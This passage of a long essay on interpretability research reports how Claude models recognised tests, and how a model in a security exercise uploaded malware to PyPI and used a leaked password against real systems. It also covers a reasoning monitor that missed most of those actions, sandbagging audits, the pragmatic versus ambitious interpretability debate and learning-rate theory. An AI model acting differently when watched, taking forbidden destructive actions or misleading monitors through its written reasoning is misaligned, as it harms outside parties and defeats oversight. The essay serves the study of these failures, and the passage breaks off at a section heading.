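The 8% is an uncertain measure of the misalignment that the tests missed, although people often cite it as one. It is the highest of 14 results, so it may be partly luck, and steering can also damage a model's reasoning. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves unprompted and may be a sign of such damage. But the comparison with random features makes it hard to dismiss the effect as general damage. The unsteered model refused in the same scenario without mentioning a test, so recognising the test may have affected its behaviour even when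 its text didn't show it.

The steering had less effect on other tests. In scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. So a good part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement was probably real.

Anthropic also tried a method that needs only the scores two models give to each possible next token:

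amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If Sonnet 4.5 gives a word a score of 2 and Sonnet 4 gives it 1, setting α to 1 produces 3. This exaggerates whatever changed between the models, and made Sonnet 4.5 remark on tests more often and earlier. The method is an easy way to spot a change but would be much worse at removing one. Setting α below zero also brings back every other habit of the old model, while steering was more selective.

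The obvious alternative to steering is to write tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use. Such tests would provide better evidence, if anyone could write them reliably. Anthropic itself called for them, and conceded that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived situations would probably not be enough. Anthropic also did not know how the model recognized tests, because steering showed only that some directions affected this recognition.

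### Claude on the real internet

In 2026 Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of an exercise. Their task in a security exercise was to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst of four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

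Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth that the search had missed. It first attributed the behaviour to a mistaken belief, because Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it instead thought the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and said it had relied too heavily on the model's own account.

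Experiments on the transcripts did most to change the company's view:

- Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.
- They added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was real stopped it from taking that route.
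- They asked whether its actions might do real harm. It admitted this 13% of the time normally, and 27% when told that the answer was private.

The researchers then examined the model's activations with two tools. The first produces a written description of what a set of activations represents. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the description indicated that the surroundings were real. The second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It detected words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions where the model was calling its surroundings simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% elsewhere. Anthropic said these results only "weakly" suggested hidden doubts, because the first tool's descriptions can contain fabricated details and the second tool gives only single words. The results agreed with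 the other experiments, and the conclusion would have been much the same without them.

Another incident looked similar but had a different cause. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model wrote that the company was real and assumed it had permission. In reruns, further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's site from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. As with Gemini, changing the text was enough to identify the cause.

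These incidents also show that relying on what models write is dangerous. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what models compute.

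Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found a partial remedy in training the model on more tasks that are impossible by permitted means and rewarding it for stopping. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise, though Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

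### Looking for planted flaws

Nobody can repeat a real investigation to see whether a team with different tools would have reached the same answer. Auditing games come closer to this comparison. In the one Amodei described, which Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, teams had different access to the same model. But a handful of teams and one model are too few to show how much each tool contributed.

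*AuditBench* (2026) describes a larger comparison using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent questions each model and tries to identify its hidden behaviour, using a different set of tools each time. The agents did best with black-box tools in which a second model writes many varied prompts, and less well with white-box tools such as sparse autoencoders and steering. This may partly reflect how well the agents could use each tool, and a skilled person might learn more from an autoencoder.

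White-box tools can also look better than they are when the person using them already knows the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models to find those that were underperforming on purpose. Autoencoders and some probes looked promising, but only in work done after the game, when the team knew which models those were. The researchers say this is not strong evidence that the team would have won the game with these tools.

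### How much understanding each case needed

| Failure | Found through | Explained through | Remedy | Would a simpler method have done? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini resists shutdown | Behaviour | Written reasoning and changed prompts | Clearer prompt | The method was already simple |
| Emergent misalignment | Behaviour | Persona features, partly written reasoning | Brief training on good data | Yes for the remedy, perhaps not for the early warning |
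| Ten failures in small models | Existing tests | Mostly left unexplained | Mostly ordinary training | Mostly simple already |
| Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests | The model's own remarks | Steering, in part | None, but steering gave a rough correction | Only with much more realistic tests |
| Claude attacks real systems | Transcript searches | Mostly edited transcripts | More alignment training, partly effective | Yes, internal evidence added little |

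Most of the failures became less frequent even though nobody came close to fully understanding these models, as was also the case with InstructGPT. Partial understanding was most useful where behaviour gave too little information, either because a problem had not yet appeared in tests or because the model could detect that it was being tested. In both cases, researchers needed only a few directions in the activations and did not have to explain the circuits behind them.

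The table is a biased sample, though, because it contains only failures that people noticed, all of them through what a model did or wrote. A model that behaved well in every test and hid its reasons would not appear in it. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and the company learned of the problem only after the model had broken into a real system. A fuller understanding of the model might have revealed this before release, but none of these cases tests whether it would.

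## The dispute between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, from December 2025

On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, urged other researchers to stop aiming for complete explanations of networks and to work on specific safety problems with whatever methods solved them. Four days later Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for his employer. Both sides accepted that nobody was close to fully understanding a leading model, but they disagreed about whether to keep trying.

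### Why half an explanation may be worth little

Nanda had already debated this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They discussed a common way to score an explanation, which is to run the model with the explanation's predictions in place of its real activations and see how much of its performance survives:

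share explained = (L<sub>baseline</sub> − L<sub>explanation</sub>) / (L<sub>baseline</sub> − L<sub>model</sub>)

Each L is a loss, and the baseline is a crude method, such as guessing from how common each word is. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7, a weak chatbot 2.1 and a strong chatbot 2.0. An explanation of the strong chatbot that performs only as well as the weak one scores 4.9/5.0, or 98%. It could leave out everything that makes the strong chatbot different, including anything dangerous. Greenblatt roughly estimated a similar gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so he wanted explanations to reach about 99%.

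Existing explanations fell far short of that. The participants guessed that replacing induction heads with code that does exactly what people say they do would recover 10–20% of the heads' effect. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. A broad description of this head recovered 77% of its effect, and a more specific one recovered 30–40%.

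Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling and said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that explanations had to reach 99%. He suspected some of the shortfall came from the test itself, because any replacement disturbs the rest of the model. He also thought GPT-4's advantage was concentrated in a few places, and that researchers might explain those without explaining everything else. The sceptics doubted that anyone could explain those places well without understanding the components that feed into them.

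They also doubted that even a complete explanation would rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The explanation might be an enormous program whose variables each make sense alone but interact in ways nobody foresees. One of them did not expect such evidence to cut the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, which would lower an initial estimate of 10% to about 1% at best. Catching a scheming model might be much easier, since one input that makes it try to take over would be enough.

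Greenblatt and Shlegeris were happy for people to fund an immature field, but they wanted its researchers to compare their methods seriously with simpler ones such as probes. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which they discussed, had similarly complained that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain things after the fact. Nanda's team came to agree with much of this, and in its 2025 post it thanked both men for making many of its points first.

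### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nanda, Engels and colleagues start with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well. Such a goal concerns future models and nobody can test it directly, so they choose a proxy task on a current model.

| Goal for future models | Proxy task on current models |
| --- | --- |
| Find hidden goals | Train a goal into a model and see whether researchers who don't know it can discover it |
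| Detect deception | Catch a model lying in realistic situations, such as when someone asks whether it faked a test |
| Control what a model learns from flawed data | Train on data in which every example contains a misleading cue, and stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data |

A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. The team cites its own work on sparse autoencoders as a cautionary example. For much of 2024, it tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of features. The error went down, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what a slightly lower error made possible. The team says it learned far more once it used autoencoders for practical tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts.

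The second rule is to try the simplest methods first: changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. Another simple method is to write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue, which had turned out to be one of the best ways to extract secrets. Researchers should develop something more complicated only when these methods fail. In the Gemini shutdown case, reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt were enough. Nanda and his colleagues no longer think that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

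Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but with a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that their findings help with. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the original model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of sentences beginning with words like "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. The original model could also reconsider fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait", which suggested that training had mostly taught the reasoning model when to reconsider. To test this, the researchers had the original model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

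The team's main example of a proxy task is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, but that work began when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way. Another of his projects went a month or two without a clear goal before it led to a direction in the activations that tracks the model's assistant persona. A strict two-week limit could easily have ended it. Nanda and his colleagues reply that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to find by chance. That may be true, but their best example still supports using proxy tasks to check discoveries more than to make them.

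### Why DeepMind's team gave up on full reverse-engineering

Before the post appeared, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The post gives several reasons for doubting that vision. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, and bigger ones keep revealing new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so the errors are not just noise. Self-repair makes it hard to learn what a component does by removing it. Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and choose words partly at random, which leaves much more to explain than a single prediction. Networks designed to be readable, such as weight-sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming efficient enough to use for leading models.

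The team's overall impression is that networks contain some clear structure, which drives their main behaviours, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks interpretability has succeeded by studying the clear structure and has made little progress on the rules of thumb.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues want reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, judged like all other work by whether it helps with real tasks. They respond "We think this might be true!" to the objection that the biggest breakthroughs come from undirected basic science, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They argue that many researchers already prefer basic science because it is satisfying, so one more researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem. They admit that it is hard to tell how many people are really working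 on full reverse-engineering, which makes this argument difficult to check.

### Gao's comparison with a debugger

Gao compares black-box experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each run reveals little, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a debugger, a programmer can pause the program and inspect all of it, and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a scheming model acts like an honest one.

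The comparison to a debugger is a good reason to want such a tool. It gives less reason to think anyone can build one, because a debugger relies on the names and structure that programmers gave their code. Researchers can already read every activation in a neural network, but they have no equivalent of the source code.

He also argues that researchers should prefer knowledge that will still apply to advanced AI, which will probably be very different from current models. People sometimes fix software by changing likely-looking settings until it works, and then don't know when it will break again. Someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of knowing which changes would make it fail. The Royal Navy lacked this kind of knowledge when it switched from lemons to limes to prevent scurvy.

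Gao also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress. Researchers can use tests such as causal scrubbing and substituting predicted activations. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so for now they use weaker tests and try to progress to stricter ones. Gao doesn't think this is a serious problem, since developers have made models far more capable without a precise definition of general intelligence.

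As an example of such progress, Gao compares his team's results with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, whose attention heads have 1,664 channels between them. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their test was also harder, because the averages they substituted came from all kinds of training text, not just similar sentences. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, since his team trained new models to be simple and the earlier team explained an existing one.

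Moving to stricter tests is hard because a test on which every method scores zero cannot show which method is better. Stricter tests also make new results look less impressive than old ones, which discourages people from publishing them. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more.

As the next step, he proposes building a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He expects to find patterns in it that would make a readable GPT-2 easier to build. DeepMind's team is wary of using small models for this purpose, because small models may have quirks that large ones don't.

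### What full understanding would consist of

A commenter asked Gao what he meant by full understanding, and found a problem with each answer he might give:

1. A person could answer any question about the system. This is impossible, because the system contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind.
2. A person could answer any question if they had time to look up the relevant parts. But to be certain, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer, which again requires all the detail.
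3. A person could give answers with strong but incomplete support. The commenter had once hoped for this, but thought that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer made it hard in practice. It was also unclear why anyone should call this ambitious, since pragmatic researchers want good partial evidence too.

Gao could answer the second point by arguing that a computer could store the explanations, like the encyclopaedia imagined earlier, and test them all. People would need to understand only the test and the entries they looked up.

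On the third point, he could say that the two kinds of researcher treat the unexplained remainder differently. A pragmatic researcher can ignore it once the task is solved, while an ambitious one has to keep reducing it. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit to the exclusive-or network A from earlier, so that it computes

relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − 2·relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1) + 10·relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 5)

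On the four binary inputs, the new unit is always 0, so the old explanation still predicts every output. But for the input (3, 3), the original network gives −4 and the altered one gives 6. A researcher who only had to explain the four binary inputs would have no reason to look further. One who had to account for every weight would find a unit that the explanation did not cover, without needing to guess which input activates it.

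This difference is real and matters most for ruling out hidden behaviour. But Gao's own measures don't fully capture it, because substituting activations on sample inputs would also miss the third unit. He would need to track unexplained weights as well as unexplained performance.

A commenter on the 2023 dialogue suggested an approach in between, in which researchers look for small sets of variables that almost completely determine some part of a network's behaviour, so that they can rule out everything else as an influence on it. Each finding would be useful by itself and could later become part of a full explanation. The findings would have to be very precise, though, because if a conclusion depends on ten findings that each hold 99% of the time, independently, all ten hold together only about 90% of the time.

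The commenter who challenged Gao wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, and thought many of them were more likely than pragmatic work to remain useful for very different AI systems. The commenter mainly objected to setting a goal that is probably impossible.

### Curiosity and planned impact

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the DeepMind post for a different reason. He thought that asking how research will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked them out.

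Rohin Shah, who had in 2020 questioned the effort required to understand networks, replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from approaches Ngo had called marginalist. He expected many partial measures, such as monitoring models' written reasoning, to substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about what a researcher should do now, because people remember them because they succeeded. Many other curious people spent their lives on questions that led nowhere. DeepMind's team similarly says that the hard part is identifying the great ideas. But a two-week limit favours ideas that show results quickly, and there is no reason to expect great ideas to do that.

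Later in the exchange, Ngo dropped the word "marginalist" and distinguished engineering from science. He said one sign of a scientific approach is that, if it works, people will know in advance that it works. Shah had said that engineering could solve misalignment, though perhaps without anyone being able to know beforehand that it would. They therefore partly agreed about what engineering can offer, but Shah was defending it as a way to make models behave well, while Ngo wanted grounds for trusting them before it was too late to change course. Ngo also worried that efforts to stop models from behaving differently in tests could turn into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

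Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that made alignment urgent. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when the field put that goal aside to pursue better scores.

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, defended curiosity with a story about glass (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, a practical product that changed people's lives. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to increase the new Dutch spyglass's magnification from about three-fold to twenty-fold. The Venetian Senate saw the instrument's military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

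A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, but had thought for years about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the story. The corrected version is fairly close to the advice of Nanda's team at DeepMind, since Galileo explored a promising area with a question in mind and found something that others could check. But his question had no practical use, and a researcher who had to connect every project to a safety goal would not have pursued one like it. Bau's goal also differs from the team's, because he wants to know what thinking is, whether or not the answer makes AI safer.

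### Whether good scores displace understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that combining the two approaches gives researchers the worst of both. Its author imagines two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving a result such as the rate of deception. Work with a model's internals is slow and resource-intensive, but pragmatic researchers compare it with black-box methods that don't have these drawbacks. Projects survive if they outperform those methods, whether or not they teach researchers anything about the model.

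The essay's example is a tool that describes activations in words, like the one in the Mythos 5 investigation. Its descriptions can contain fabrications, which makes it unreliable for monitoring. The tool also doesn't explain any mechanism, because nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of a description.

This criticism applies well to a project that only tries to raise a score, but less well to the proxy tasks that DeepMind's team recommends for research on understanding, such as finding a planted goal or predicting the effect of a change to the prompt. If a tool reports thoughts the model didn't have, a test with a known right answer should expose the error. When a black-box method does better at a task, people who care about the task should use it. The lasting problem is that proxy tasks can't test for understanding that will be useful only later, for tasks that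 nobody can set yet.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the goal. The four binary inputs were a proxy that did not rule these out, since both exclusive-or networks passed.

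Joshi and colleagues use refusals as an example. If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses requests, those activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. But the result doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the same change will work against a new jailbreak. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They concede that evidence about what would have happened in one particular case, which is the strongest kind, is exceptionally difficult to get. They therefore explain the limits of proxy tasks more clearly than how to overcome them.

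Choosing methods by their scores also makes a proxy less reliable. *Balancing rigor and utility* (2026), a review that broadly supports the DeepMind team's change of direction, considers this the main risk of that change. Suppose researchers try 100 methods that are useless for the real goal, and each has a 5% chance of passing the proxy task because of some quirk. The chance that at least one passes is over 99%. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on an easy benchmark but fail against a model that deceived people strategically. The team recommends continuing to look for ways in which success on the proxy could fail to carry over to the goal, and changing the proxy when that happens.

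Some proxies may fail because future models are more capable. One commenter on the DeepMind post expected that writing the start of a model's answer for it would stop working once models learned to detect this, and suggested testing the method on a current model trained to recognize it. The reply was that such artificial models are useful for testing one specific prediction, but that researchers who explore them freely may find things that are true only of those models.

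### Facts, time and the division of effort

Experiments could settle several of these disagreements. One is whether the messy part of a network is really messy or, as Cammarata thinks, only looks that way with current tools. Another is whether patterns in a readable GPT-1 would recur in large models. A third is whether methods that pass proxy tasks today will work on future systems. This is hard to test early, but researchers can check whether methods that worked on last year's models still work on this year's.

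The disagreement about time is partly separate from the rest of the dispute. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that advanced AI arrives in two to five. Gao's plan to work up from GPT-1 is much less attractive if advanced AI is only a few years away. But more time would not settle the dispute, because the team says it would want frequent feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away. One commenter instead concluded from short timelines that interpretability researchers should consider campaigning for more time.

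The two sides are closer on how to divide effort than their titles suggest. DeepMind's team wants some people to continue with basic science, and Gao says that good feedback is essential to a healthy field. Barez and colleagues count six research orientations in interpretability and say that none is best for every purpose. The remaining question is which approach the next researcher to join should take, and the answer depends on what everyone else is doing. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, long committed to decomposing networks completely, had also moved towards nearer-term safety work. By the DeepMind team's reasoning, this move strengthens the case for the next researcher to choose the ambitious approach.

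## Mathematical theory that does not read individual components, 2013 to 2026

Ambitious and pragmatic researchers both study models after training, while many theorists study training itself. These theorists try to predict what a network will learn and how quickly. Their results usually cover whole families of networks, so they don't need to explain the neurons or circuits of any particular one.

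In April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of this kind was emerging. They call it learning mechanics because training moves a network through the space of possible weights, much as forces move objects through physical space. Too many weights interact to track each one, so they hope to predict averages instead, as physicists do for a gas. They give five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

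| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Example in physics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases that people can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear functions | A weight on a spring |
| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks | The ideal gas law |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
| Settings that people can study separately | Learning rates that suit any width | The number that predicts whether a flow is turbulent |
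| Patterns that recur across systems | Similar representations in different models | Different materials that behave alike as they change phase |

### A network that people can solve exactly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, studied networks whose units only multiply and add. In the smallest version, an input x passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so the output is abx. Suppose the right answer is always sx, where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. With suitably scaled inputs, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and training in very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

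da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both change very slowly while they are small. Growth then speeds up, and it stops when u reaches s. The time from a small starting value u<sub>0</sub> to half of s is ln((s − u<sub>0</sub>)/u<sub>0</sub>)/(2s). For u<sub>0</sub> = 0.001, this is about 1.9 when s = 2 and 6.2 when s = 0.5.

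| Time | Share of the strong pattern learned (s = 2) | Share of the weak pattern learned (s = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 99% | 4% |
| 6 | 100% | 45% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |

This order comes from the second layer. A network with a single weight w would follow dw/dt = s − w and get halfway to s after about 0.69 units of time, however strong the pattern was.

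In a larger linear network, each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. With suitable starting weights, the patterns don't interfere, and each follows the equation above with its own s. Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks that learned 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching family tree. The formula came close to the learning curves of linear networks with small random starting weights and of networks with nonlinear units. They warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

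None of this requires knowing what a hidden unit does. The patterns can be divided among the hidden units in countless ways without changing the learning curves. Someone who examined the units one by one would find something different in each network and could easily miss what the networks have in common.

Language models also seem to learn some patterns well before others. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, small models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later how to match nested brackets. If good behaviour depends on many weak patterns, such as exceptions to a rule, a model may learn the rule long before the exceptions. The linear network cannot compute even exclusive-or, so it is only an analogy for how language models learn.

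### Wide networks, sharpness and recurring patterns

A network with many units in each layer can be easier to describe than one with a few, because averages over the units become more predictable. Theorists get two different results for very wide networks, depending on how much they scale down the output. In the lazy regime, they divide the output by the square root of the width, and each weight barely moves during training. Many tiny changes add up to change the output, but the hidden units still respond to much the same things as they did at their random start. In the rich regime, they divide by the width itself, so the weights have to move further and the network learns new features.

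The same difference appears in small networks. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units grew and lined up with the smaller network's three. When they multiplied it by 30, the units hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Interpretability researchers would have found learned features only in the first case, so the theory helps to explain when there are such features to find.

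A simple law also describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Suppose the loss is ½hw², where w is a single weight and h is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η, which sets the step's size, multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If η = 0.1 and h = 19, the multiplier is −0.9 and w gets closer to the minimum at each step, but if h = 21, the multiplier is −1.1 and w swings further away. The threshold is h = 2/η, which is 20 in this example. In experiments with three kinds of image classifier, trained on all their data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists can explain that it stops rising because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, but they can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

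The evidence for recurring patterns is more mixed. Image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. As language models improve, they also seem to represent things more like vision models do. If that is right, researchers could apply much of what they learn from one model to others. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge recent work showing that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

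### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The most useful result so far concerns the learning rate. Training takes too long if the rate is too low and fails if it is too high. Developers usually find a good value by trying many, which is too expensive with a very large model. Copying the best value from a small model often doesn't work. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that in a simple image classifier, the best value changed by about a factor of ten as the width increased from 256 to 8,192.

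A network with one linear hidden layer shows why. It has n hidden units and computes

f(x) = (v<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + v<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>)x

Developers normally start each u at a random value of around 1 and each v at around 1/√n. One training step adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the error. The changes to the v values add θ(u<sub>1</sub>² + … + u<sub>n</sub>²), or about θn, to the multiplier of x. A step that suits a width of 256 is therefore about 32 times too large for a width of 8,192.

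Maximal update parameterisation rescales each layer's starting weights and learning rate. In this example, each v starts at around 1/n, its learning rate is n times lower, and the learning rate for each u is n times higher. The changes to the v's and to the u's then each contribute about θ.

| Width | Change after one step, standard scaling | Change after one step, maximal update parameterisation |
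| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | About 257θ | About 2θ |
| 8,192 | About 8,193θ | About 2θ |

Lowering every learning rate in a wide network would also prevent the blow-up, but other parts, such as the activations that represent each word, would then hardly change during training. The new scaling makes all the layers learn at a similar pace, so a learning rate that works at one width should work at another.

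Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for good settings on a model with about 40 million parameters and copied them to the large one. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

| | 6.7 billion parameters, copied settings | 6.7 billion, original settings | 13 billion, published results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on new text | 1.98 | 2.03 | Not comparable |
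| Choosing a sensible ending, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| Predicting a passage's last word, a few examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |

Across all the tests, the model with copied settings did about as well as the published model twice its size. But its comparison with the model using the original settings was unreliable, because the two differed in more than their settings. The team mistakenly gave the model with the original settings a different way of representing word positions, and that model used 16-bit numbers while the one with copied settings used 32-bit numbers.

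A smaller experiment on translation is better evidence. The team compared two ways to use the same amount of compute: trying five settings on a model with 40 million parameters, or trying 64 on a model with four million and copying the best to the larger model. They repeated each search 25 times. The median score on a standard measure of translation quality was 35.0 for direct tuning and 35.3 for copying. Copying was also more reliable, with a 25th percentile of 35.3 compared with 33.6 for direct tuning. Training failed when the team copied settings without the new scaling.

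The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It predicts that both the best settings and the loss converge as networks get wider. If they converged equally fast, the small model would be useful for tuning only once it was as good as the large one, and there would be no need to train the large one. In practice the best settings converge much sooner, and in 2022 nobody knew why. Later research suggests that these settings depend on a few statistics of the weights that change little with width.

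Learning-rate transfer is a good example of theory that saves money without anyone examining a trained model's components. It resembles Carnot's work on engines in its generality, since it applies to networks that have learned entirely different things. For the same reason, developers cannot use it to find out what their model has learned.

### What the theory cannot do yet

Scaling laws are still empirical formulas. Nobody can predict their exponents from the data and architecture of a realistic model, though Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory to do so. Theorists also lack a solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs and covers more than special cases.

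A deeper limitation is that theorists' equations alone cannot identify a feature that stands for deception. Theorists have no agreed definition of a feature, and they often work with simplified data, such as random numbers, in which there are no dogs or lies to represent. They simplify because the meaningful patterns in real data are so hard to put into equations. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph. Nobody can do this, which is why people train networks for the job.

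Some sceptics point out that decades of searching have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep learning is fairly recent, so researchers now have much more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is a fair reason for patience, but developers who expect dangerous systems within a few years need something sooner.

Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of small parts of the process can be useful long before anyone has a complete one, as learning-rate transfer shows. They answer critics who care only about a model's overall behaviour by arguing that deep learning needs a physics (learning mechanics), a biology (mechanistic interpretability) and a psychology, which would cover a model's personality and goals.

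### Measuring how simple a solution is

Singular learning theory is a more developed attempt to connect training with what the trained network computes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues used it to argue that training can favour a simple, misaligned solution over a complicated, aligned one. The theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the set of weights that meet a loss threshold shrinks as the threshold falls.

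For example, if the loss is w², keeping it below 0.0001 requires w to be within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to be within 0.1. The acceptable range is proportional to the permitted loss raised to the power λ, so λ is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴, and a lower λ means a simpler solution.

Counting weights would be misleading. In the two-weight linear network, every pair of weights with ab = s fits perfectly, so the best solutions form a curve. If s isn't zero, λ is ½, the same as for one ordinary weight.

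Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network without interpreting any of its parts, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that ideas from the theory have been a useful guide to how structure develops during training. But most proven results are about an idealised learner, and λ doesn't show which solution the network has found. A model that tells the truth and a model that says whatever people approve of might be about equally complex. To tell them apart, researchers still have to examine what the models compute or test them in situations where they would behave differently.

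AI systems have started to speed up the mathematics. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a researcher at the startup Resolution used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem that singular learning theory relies on. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code. The company has since used the result to extend parts of the theory.

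### Estimating behaviour without running the network

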